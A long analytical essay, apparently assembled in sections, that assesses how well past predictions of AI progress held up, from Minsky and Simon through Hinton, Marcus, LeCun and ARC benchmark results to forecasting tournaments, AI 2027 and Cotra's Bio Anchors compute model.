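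Minsky's 1967 prediction is less famous than one from 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The table omits the 1970 prediction because Minsky denied making it. The article also misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent time with the reporter said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context.

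Muehlhauser also defends Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But even if machines were better at every job, people would have a comparative advantage where the machines' lead was smallest. Simon's remarks about employment are therefore compatible with a literal reading of his prediction, which did not come true in that sense.

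### Doing a task and doing a job

Hinton told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, opened his 2022 Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* with this prediction and replied that no radiologist had lost a job to deep learning. In March 2024 he wrote that this was still true.

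Hinton and Marcus used different measures. Hinton predicted that software would be better at reading scans, which supported his advice about training only if reading scans was most of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also have to know the patient's history, and Marcus points out in his essay that the AI systems relied almost entirely on images. He also reports a consensus by 2022 that radiology was harder for machines than it looked, so the prediction failed on Hinton's own measure too. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

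Self-driving cars ran into a similar problem. A car that drives well on ordinary roads must also handle rare, varied and dangerous situations before it can work as a driverless taxi. In one of Marcus's examples, a Tesla failed to recognise a person in the road holding a stop sign, and its driver had to take over. Musk made his robotaxi prediction in April 2019. By that December the industry's expectations had become vaguer and more restrained, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Mind Matters' *Just a light frost*.

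Sceptics have also made mistakes about driverless cars. When Marcus reviewed his essay in 2024, he wrote that there was still no commercial rollout. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, had opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was charging passengers in San Francisco by 2023. Predicted dates for when driverless taxis will "arrive" can differ by years, depending on whether service in one city counts.

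### Walls made of money

In the second half of 2019, several people in the industry said that deep learning was running out of affordable computing power. Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, said in July that the cost kept him up at night. OpenAI had found that the compute used by the most advanced systems was growing tenfold a year, and VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019) quotes Pesenti as saying that nobody could keep up that pace. He expected companies to keep using more compute and gaining from it, but more slowly.

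In December he went further, saying that a top experiment might cost seven figures, but "it's not going to go to nine or ten figures" (Knight 2019, *Is AI Development About to Hit Wall*). He also said the field would hit a wall at some point, and in many ways already had.

The July version was a good forecast. Epoch AI later estimated that the training compute of leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year, well below tenfold. The December version proved wrong within three years. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said it had cost more than $100 million. Pesenti was right that the growth rate had to fall, but he judged what companies would pay by what they were paying in 2019. Budgets depend partly on results, and investors raised the limit by supplying more money when larger models turned out to be useful.

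Naveen Rao of Intel made a milder complaint that November. According to BigDATAwire's *Deep Learning Has Hit a Wall, Intel's Rao Says* (2019), he said neural networks were growing faster than hardware could support, and that the solution was to rethink how processors, networks and memory work together. He was describing an engineering problem, which the headline exaggerated by calling it a wall. Rao ran the division that sold Intel's AI products, so he had a commercial reason to say that hardware needed fixing.

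Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, did the calculation properly. They examined 1,058 papers and estimated how much more compute researchers had used as error rates fell on five benchmarks. Their main formula was a power law:

compute ∝ (1/error)^α

The best system at the time had an error rate of 11.5% on ImageNet. Getting to 5% means dividing the error by 2.3, so the compute has to rise by a factor of 2.3^α. Training a model at the 2020 level cost very roughly $1 million. The paper contains three values of α that bear on this target, and they give very different bills:

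| Basis for α | α | Compute multiplied by | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 4 | 28 | $28 million |
| Operations in one pass through the network | 9 | 1,800 | $1.8 billion |
| Hardware and time used in training | 14 | 116,000 | $116 billion |

The published figure of about $100 billion matches the last row. An exponential formula fitted the data roughly as well but put the cost of the same target at $10^19, about 100,000 times the world's annual output. Thompson and colleagues published both projections and did not expect anyone to pay either amount. They used the projections to show how much more efficient the methods had to become, and concluded that progress would stagnate without such improvements.

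It is hard to say whether the prediction about ImageNet was right. Google's CoCa model brought the error rate down to 9% in 2022, but Curtis Northcutt and colleagues had estimated in 2021 that about 6% of the test images were mislabeled. Label errors may therefore have kept models from reaching the 5% target before cost did. By 2022, researchers had also shifted their attention to language models, and few people would have paid $1 billion for a better score on image classification.

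Chollet, then a Google engineer, wrote in December 2017 that deep learning had "entered diminishing returns territory" in 2016–2017 on most problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. Marcus quoted the remark at the top of *Deep Learning*, a critique he finished that winter, and suggested that the field might be approaching a wall. But under a power law, returns diminish from the beginning. With an α of 14, each halving of the error takes about 16,000 times as much compute as the last, in 2012 as well as in 2017. Progress can still continue for a long time if budgets grow and methods improve quickly enough. To predict a plateau, Chollet would have needed to say that returns were falling faster than bigger budgets and better methods could offset.

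### Four walls for language models

LeCun gave his example in a January 2022 podcast interview. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. He thought this was so obvious that no text explained it, and that even a far larger successor to GPT-3 would therefore never learn it from reading. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots could answer such questions.

LeCun's prediction failed because he was wrong about what text contains. Few people write that objects move with tables, but they write a great deal about trays, trains and spilled drinks, and a model can learn the general pattern from these. A correct answer doesn't show that the model understands motion as a child does, or could control a robot. LeCun might have been right if he had predicted failure at a physical task, but he chose a question that a person could type, which training on text was likely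 to help a model answer.

Marcus was more careful in the 2022 essay than its title suggests. He wrote that deep learning might be running into scaling limits, and cited evidence that larger models had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. To show GPT-3's weakness, he and a colleague had given it a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice. The model continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying. A year after the essay, GPT-4 was far better at such problems, but Marcus had not given a score that would count against his claim if a later model reached it.

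Marcus has graded his own essay twice. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (March 2024), he went through 21 of its points and marked none of them wrong. Several were not predictions, such as the statement that few fields have had more hype. He called the essay "right on the money", though he would have softened the title slightly to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all.

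His second grading followed the release of DeepSeek-R1. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus says the essay's key claim was that adding data and compute to existing language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He concedes that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing long reports from web sources, might work. He also counts R1 as support for his proposal to combine neural networks with symbolic rules, because DeepSeek used a rule-based program to reward correct answers. This is a generous reading, since the program marked answers during training, but the finished model that solves the problems is an ordinary neural network.

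In November 2024, the claim that scaling was yielding smaller gains began to come from AI companies as well as critics. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. The newsletter post *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* assessed his remarks, and its author later credited the phrase to Marcus. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and most users found it a modest improvement.

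The reports were right about the method, at least for a time. Anyone who read them as a forecast for AI in general was wrong, because OpenAI had already released o1 and reasoning models improved quickly over the next year. The claim about the method may not last either. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of its development, attributed part of a very large gain to better pretraining and said he saw no sign of a plateau. Pretraining can improve without being scaled up, so he and Sutskever could both be right.

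GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, and disappointed many people. Marcus called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Yet by METR's measurements, its gain over o3, released less than four months earlier, implies a doubling of the time horizon about every six months, slightly faster than the long-run trend. Part of the disappointment probably came from the name. People compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 and expected a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but much of the improvement had already arrived in smaller releases. Companies choose which model gets a new version number, so version numbers are a poor measure of progress.

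### What Marcus and LeCun have not lost

The failed examples do not disprove the sceptics' central claim, held by both Marcus and LeCun, that scaling language models alone will not produce human-level intelligence. Neither thinks such intelligence is impossible. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain.

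LeCun argues that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but that no system can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, which contains too much unpredictable detail. He therefore wants systems to predict an abstract description of what comes next and ignore the rest, as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. A system that can do this has what he calls a world model. It can predict the results of possible actions and search for a series of actions that reaches a goal, even in a situation that is new to it. He thinks a pure language model can't do this, and that experts can't make up for it by writing more training answers, because people will always ask something the answers don't cover.

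He also estimates that a person would need about 400,000 years to read the text that trains a large model, and that a small child takes in about as much raw information through vision alone, as Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*. This doesn't show how much either source teaches, because the comparison counts raw data and much of what a child sees is repetitive. But it does make it plausible that text leaves out a good deal.

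Benchmark gains since 2024 can't refute this, because developers achieved them by adding reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools, not just by scaling up GPT-3. LeCun says models that produce many candidate answers and select the best with a second network are "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). Marcus likewise takes the need for new techniques as confirmation. What happened in November 2024 supports them both, since OpenAI, with more money and experience of scaling than almost anyone, changed its approach when pretraining alone brought smaller gains.

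The pattern of language models' successes also fits LeCun's account fairly well. He accepts that they work for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the output and training can reward output that passes. In its November 2026 update, METR found much the same division between tasks that a computer can score and tasks that require judgement.

However, the sceptics' claim is about one method, so it implies a plateau only if the missing pieces take a long time to find. Marcus and LeCun have given much less evidence for a long delay than for the method's limits. LeCun had focused on world models and Marcus on symbolic rules, but other additions helped most from 2024 onwards. LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, a company built around world models, so his forecast and his business depend on the same judgement.

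For years he championed self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data. He worked on video because he thought success there would carry over to everything else. He tells Manyika he had not expected the approach to succeed first and most dramatically with text.

### The ARC benchmarks

In 2019 Chollet published a test for the kind of claim that Marcus and LeCun make. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising earlier ones helps little. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy.

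GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. At that pace, models would have needed another 76 years to solve every puzzle. But in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet accepted this as a real advance and attributed it to a new kind of system rather than a larger GPT-4. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 98%, at 52 cents a puzzle.

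Chollet had said that scaling up pretraining would not solve ARC, and scores over the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o supported his claim. But anyone who used those scores to forecast when AI would solve ARC would have been badly wrong, because the scores applied only to that method, and the method later changed.

The foundation has since made harder versions. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, a system has to explore small games without instructions and work out the goal. People can solve all of them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 0.5% for the best model at launch, and its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for the model of that name in July. A score near zero at launch is weak evidence of a ceiling, because the designers choose tasks that people can do and current models can't.

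On September 3 the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each score used a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness passes on what the model sees, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier game stays in its memory. The model got 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model and which the foundation uses for comparisons. It got 99.9% with a harness that had memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

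The 37-point gap comes from the harness rather than progress over time, since both scores are for the same model on the same day. The higher score isn't necessarily misleading, because people who use the model may have those features too. But only that score would have disproved a prediction that no system would pass 90% in 2026. The harness also makes it harder to tell which method deserves the credit. If software around the model supplies the memory it needs to solve a game, a sceptic can reasonably say that the language model didn't solve it alone.

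### Why the score can't be a success rate

The predictions in the table are too selective a sample to show that people who predict leaps are always wrong or that ceilings rarely hold. People remember these predictions because they were bold, because famous people made them, or because the outcome was embarrassing. Anyone who correctly predicted in 2016 that radiologists would still be busy in 2021 got no attention for it.

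The predictions are not independent either. Pesenti and Thompson's group both relied on OpenAI's finding that compute was growing tenfold a year, and Marcus built on Chollet, so a single mistake can cause several predictions to fail. Muehlhauser found a similar lack of independence in a larger collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI, 46 of which came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who gathered online in the 1990s, and people who answered one blogger's questions in 2011 and 2012. The organisation that assembled the collection had ties to the second group, and he suspects that searchers with other contacts would have found different forecasts.

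The record also overrepresents optimists. The vast majority of early AI publications contain no prediction of how fast the field would move, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their peers. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected adult human-level intelligence to take more than 50 years, and only 27% expected it within 20.

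A prediction that AI will leap forward by a certain date is proved wrong if the date passes without the leap, but a predicted ceiling with no deadline looks correct until a system exceeds it. Marcus's view that deep learning alone won't produce trustworthy AI has not been disproved since 2022, but the same would be true of any other claim that something won't happen, as long as it hasn't happened yet.

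Muehlhauser found that hype was less common in AI's past than many people assume when they infer that today's forecasts must be too optimistic. Expectations of human-level AI peaked between 1956 and about 1973. After that, experts seldom discussed it as a medium-term prospect, partly because early failures had made them cautious. His collection contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992.

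During the AI boom of the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that applied the rules of human specialists to a narrow task. One of them, R1, configured computer orders and was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation about $40 million a year by 1986. Investors overestimated the market, but few researchers were promising general intelligence. AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" in a 1984 panel discussion, where they warned that expectations were too high.

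This weakens the argument from past hype but doesn't show that current forecasts are sound. One period of overconfidence among a few founders is also a small sample. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus would have persuaded him in 1965, but admits that he can't read the report without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

*Just a light frost*, written by Brendan Dixon around the end of 2019, shows how easily pessimistic remarks can be mistaken for a turning point. Dixon had predicted another AI winter a year earlier, and he took the worries that leading researchers voiced at a conference that December as a sign that it was beginning. OpenAI published GPT-3 about five months later. The researchers he quoted had mostly made narrower points about what existing systems lacked, such as Yoshua Bengio's remark that a system trained on one video game can't play any other.

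### How the better predictions differed

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made one of the best early forecasts. In 1963 he considered three approaches to machine intelligence, including heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb, and simulated networks of nerve cells. He expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. He thought simulated networks had a long-range future but would produce little that was spectacular "within the next decade or two" unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. The largest simulations had a few thousand cells, while the brain has billions, and nobody would have known how to connect that many even if they could build them.

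The window he predicted for neural networks ended in 1983, three years before backpropagation became popular. Muehlhauser, who quotes the forecast, also records a 1961 discussion in which Shannon suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, one in which groups of components would perform each function together and no single component would have a simple job. This is a fair description of the networks that took over both tasks half a century later, though Shannon didn't claim to know when anyone would build such a machine.

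Shannon tied each forecast to a method, a period and a reason that others could check. Most of the better ceiling predictions at least name a method. Dreyfus was right about symbolic programs, the 2024 press reports were right about pretraining, and Chollet was right about language models on ARC. These predictions sounded wrong only when the people making them, or their readers, extended them to computers or to AI as a whole.

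The worst predictions usually depended on an untested belief about what a task requires. Simon and Hofstadter thought chess required general intelligence, LeCun thought that knowing what happens when someone pushes a table required experience of the physical world, and Hinton thought radiology was mainly reading images. Each forecaster understood the technology well but misjudged the task. Such beliefs are hard to test before a machine can do the task, but forecasters can at least state them separately from their predictions, so that other people, such as working radiologists, can object.

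The mathematician I. J. Good gave dates and ranges in his forecasts of machine intelligence, but the ranges were much too narrow. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 his best guess for a machine that would set off explosive progress was 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in 1994, give or take ten years, but 2004 passed without one.

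John McCarthy, another founder of the field, gave a much wider range in 1977, when he said that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". That prediction cannot be proved wrong before 2477. Good's range was too confident and McCarthy's was too wide to plan around, but both men showed how uncertain they were. None of the fourteen predictions in the table came with a probability. Hinton called his "completely obvious", but we can't tell whether he was 80% or 99% sure.

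## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and timeline models

Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking for a probability or a number and setting a date when the organisers will check the answer. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Hinton would have scored 0.64 on his prediction about radiologists if he had given it a probability of 80%, and 0.98 if he had given it 99%.

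### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI or climate change. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

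| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so the errors were not independent. A change of method may also explain part of the surprise. The Olympiad result came ten months after OpenAI released o1, a kind of reasoning model that nobody had built when the tournament took place.

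The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules tend to predict well. The median forecast was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Accuracy on these questions also did not correlate with forecasters' views about long-term risk, so the results don't yet show whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust.

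### Forecasts that soon looked too low

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

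A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a gain of a few problems looks like five years of progress in a few weeks. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% would have meant about two problems, so the forecast for 2026 was about three problems too low.

In its next forecast of this kind, the panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

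Models had not yet exceeded the experts' forecast, but it left almost no room for progress over the remaining seven months. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's old long-run trend. The median expert's forecast was therefore close to an extrapolation of that trend, which underestimated the pace of progress.

The same experts expected growth to slow sharply in later years. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, although eight hours is only 1.2 doublings from their 2026 median of 3.4 hours. Someone who held both median views would expect the horizon to double every two and a half to three years after 2026. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028.

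Ajeya Cotra's forecast also followed a trend, though she allowed for some acceleration. In a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she recalls predicting on January 14 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. At the time, the longest horizon was about five hours. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

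Cotra's January median implied a doubling every five months, and her new one implied a doubling every 3.3 months or less. This is a large revision after one very uncertain measurement, but she relied more on the results for individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take a person over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

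Cotra also gave a reason to expect the horizon to grow faster as it lengthens. A team can split up a month-long project more easily than an hour of debugging, so an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by handing out pieces to copies of itself. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. She also doubts that METR can write long enough tasks to measure such horizons, so her revised forecast may never be properly scored.

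### Forecasts for 2025, and a scenario that ran ahead

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey that produced better forecasts of benchmarks. Around the end of 2024 it asked for predictions about the following year, and 421 people answered. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

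| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
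| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Among the benchmarks, the forecast for Cybench was the least accurate. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny, so their forecasts were partly predictions of what companies would disclose. The SWE-bench Verified forecast of 88% was slightly higher than the share of problems that any model in Epoch AI's own tests had ever solved.

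The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue to only double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the right starting point, tripling would have given about $19 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge skill. Cotra came third in the survey overall. A year later she made her forecast for 2026, which she called much too conservative after a month.

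People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. Someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires can expect rapid gains on them and still think AGI is decades away.

*AI 2027*, the best-known detailed scenario, predicted faster progress in its first year than actually occurred. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. The group's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace.

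That figure depends on how the predictions are combined. The group averaged them by category because seven of the 15 concerned compute. Without this step, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The grade for time horizons also depended on which forecast the group used. The time horizons METR measured advanced at 1.04 times the pace of the central version of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of an erroneous curve the group had published.

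The group found progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

The prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research scored badly because the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up after publishing its scenario. It did so because a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The group's new estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its old one for early 2025. In a reply to readers, the group said this arguably made the grade too harsh, since the speed-up had grown over the year.

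If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the group estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. Its members' expectations moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time horizon data, including the result for Opus 4.6. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep rather than all its human programmers if it had to choose.

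In these records, whether benchmark forecasts were too slow or too fast depends on who made them. The institute's broad panels expected slower progress than occurred, while people who already expected rapid progress were about right on average and sometimes too fast. Forecasts of real-world effects had no consistent direction of error, even within one group. The AI Digest's forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern threefold, and the AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI would help researchers but slightly underestimated revenue.

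Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is a large exception, because customers pay for tools they at least expect to be useful. One year's results on a handful of measures can't settle whether Patel is right.

### How Bio Anchors turned compute into a date

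No tournament has yet scored forecasts of AGI. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition required a system to outperform the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, because the date applies only to the 80% of cases in which it happens.

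People who calculate a date for AGI, rather than rely on judgment, have usually based it on compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach to Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that machines would match the brain's operations per second, and so reach AGI, by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

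Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, usually called *Bio Anchors*, counted the compute needed to train such a system instead of the compute needed to run it. Its logic fits in one formula:

years until AGI = log(R/C) / log(p·a)

C is the compute used in today's largest training run, and R is the compute that would be enough to train AGI with today's methods. Physical compute grows by a factor of p each year. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of a each year. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of p·a each year.

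Nobody knew how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. Most started from the computing capacity of the human brain and differed in how far ahead the system would have to plan, from seconds to years, because longer tasks take more compute to learn. The largest guess counted every calculation in every animal brain over the course of evolution. The median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

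These anchors, which critics attacked as arbitrary, turned out to matter little. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the high and low guesses roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, gives almost the same dates.

*Astral Codex Ten* says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and that the report's conclusion was about twenty years too late. That judgement is based on newer forecasts, since the 2050s have not happened, and the institute's experts still gave a median of 2050 a few months ago. The growth forecast can already be compared with data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

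### How one rate moves the date by decades

The comparison comes from John Crox's 2025 report card on a model that Tom Davidson built in 2023. Davidson added to Cotra's model the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Astral Codex Ten gives these as 3.6 for physical compute and 3.0 for algorithmic progress, which multiply to about 10.7.

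The essay gives 3.6 times a year as both the growth Cotra expected in effective compute and the growth that occurred in physical compute, which may be a coincidence. If Cotra expected 3.6 in total and 1.3 from algorithms, she expected physical compute to grow about 2.8 times a year, which is reasonably close to the actual 3.6. Crox's own comparison had a larger gap, with effective compute growing about 2.5 times a year in Davidson's model and 12 times in reality. On the essay's figures, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale.

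A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI needs 10^12 times the effective compute of 2020, roughly the distance that *Astral Codex Ten* mentions. Let physical compute grow 2.8 times a year until 2030. No company can multiply its spending indefinitely, so after that let it grow only 1.4 times a year as chips get cheaper. Algorithmic progress is the only thing that differs between the rows:

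| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute to 2030 | Growth after 2030 | Year the target is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3.1 times | 1.5 times | 2068 |
| 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 1.8 times | 2055 |
| 1.7 times | 4.8 times | 2.4 times | 2044 |
| 3 times | 8.4 times | 4.2 times | 2034 |
| 10 times | 28 times | 14 times | 2028 |

Raising the annual rate of algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3 brings the date forward by about 20 years, because the gain compounds and algorithms provide most of the growth once spending levels off. In the second row, needing ten times as much compute would delay AGI by only about four years. The choice of biological anchor therefore affects the date less than a small change in an annual rate does.

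The corrected growth rates only partly explain why Crox's model reached about 2030, although *Astral Codex Ten* attributes the result to them. Those rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the estimate of the effective compute required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Crox lowered it because he judged that the systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he called hard to ground in evidence.

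Cotra's rate of 1.3 a year came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a rate of 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered this to 1.3 because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark like ImageNet but could not yet test whether a change reduced the compute needed to train AGI. In the table, this adjustment alone accounts for 11 of the 20 years.

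The adjustment was reasonable but turned out to be in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the target, and that it is slower where researchers have already made the easy gains. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019. Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

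A blogger known as Nostalgebraist quoted that warning and complained that a model that looked complicated depended on a few rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for such rates when she should have used ranges that could change over time. With ranges, her model would have shown more uncertainty. Instead, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

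### Why the rate is still poorly known

The "actual" rate of 3 is an estimate too. Epoch AI reviewed the research in 2026 and found error bars that ran from about 1.1 times a year to 300. The main estimates for language models were:

| Study | Estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (main method) | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
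| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The last range is an 80% interval, and the others are about 95%. In the simplified calculation above, the 2024 study's range would put AGI between 2025 and 2048. The 2025 date is plainly wrong, but the data behind the estimate don't rule it out. Either the rate is lower than 64 or the target is further away than 10^12, and a forecaster can't tell which from the date alone.

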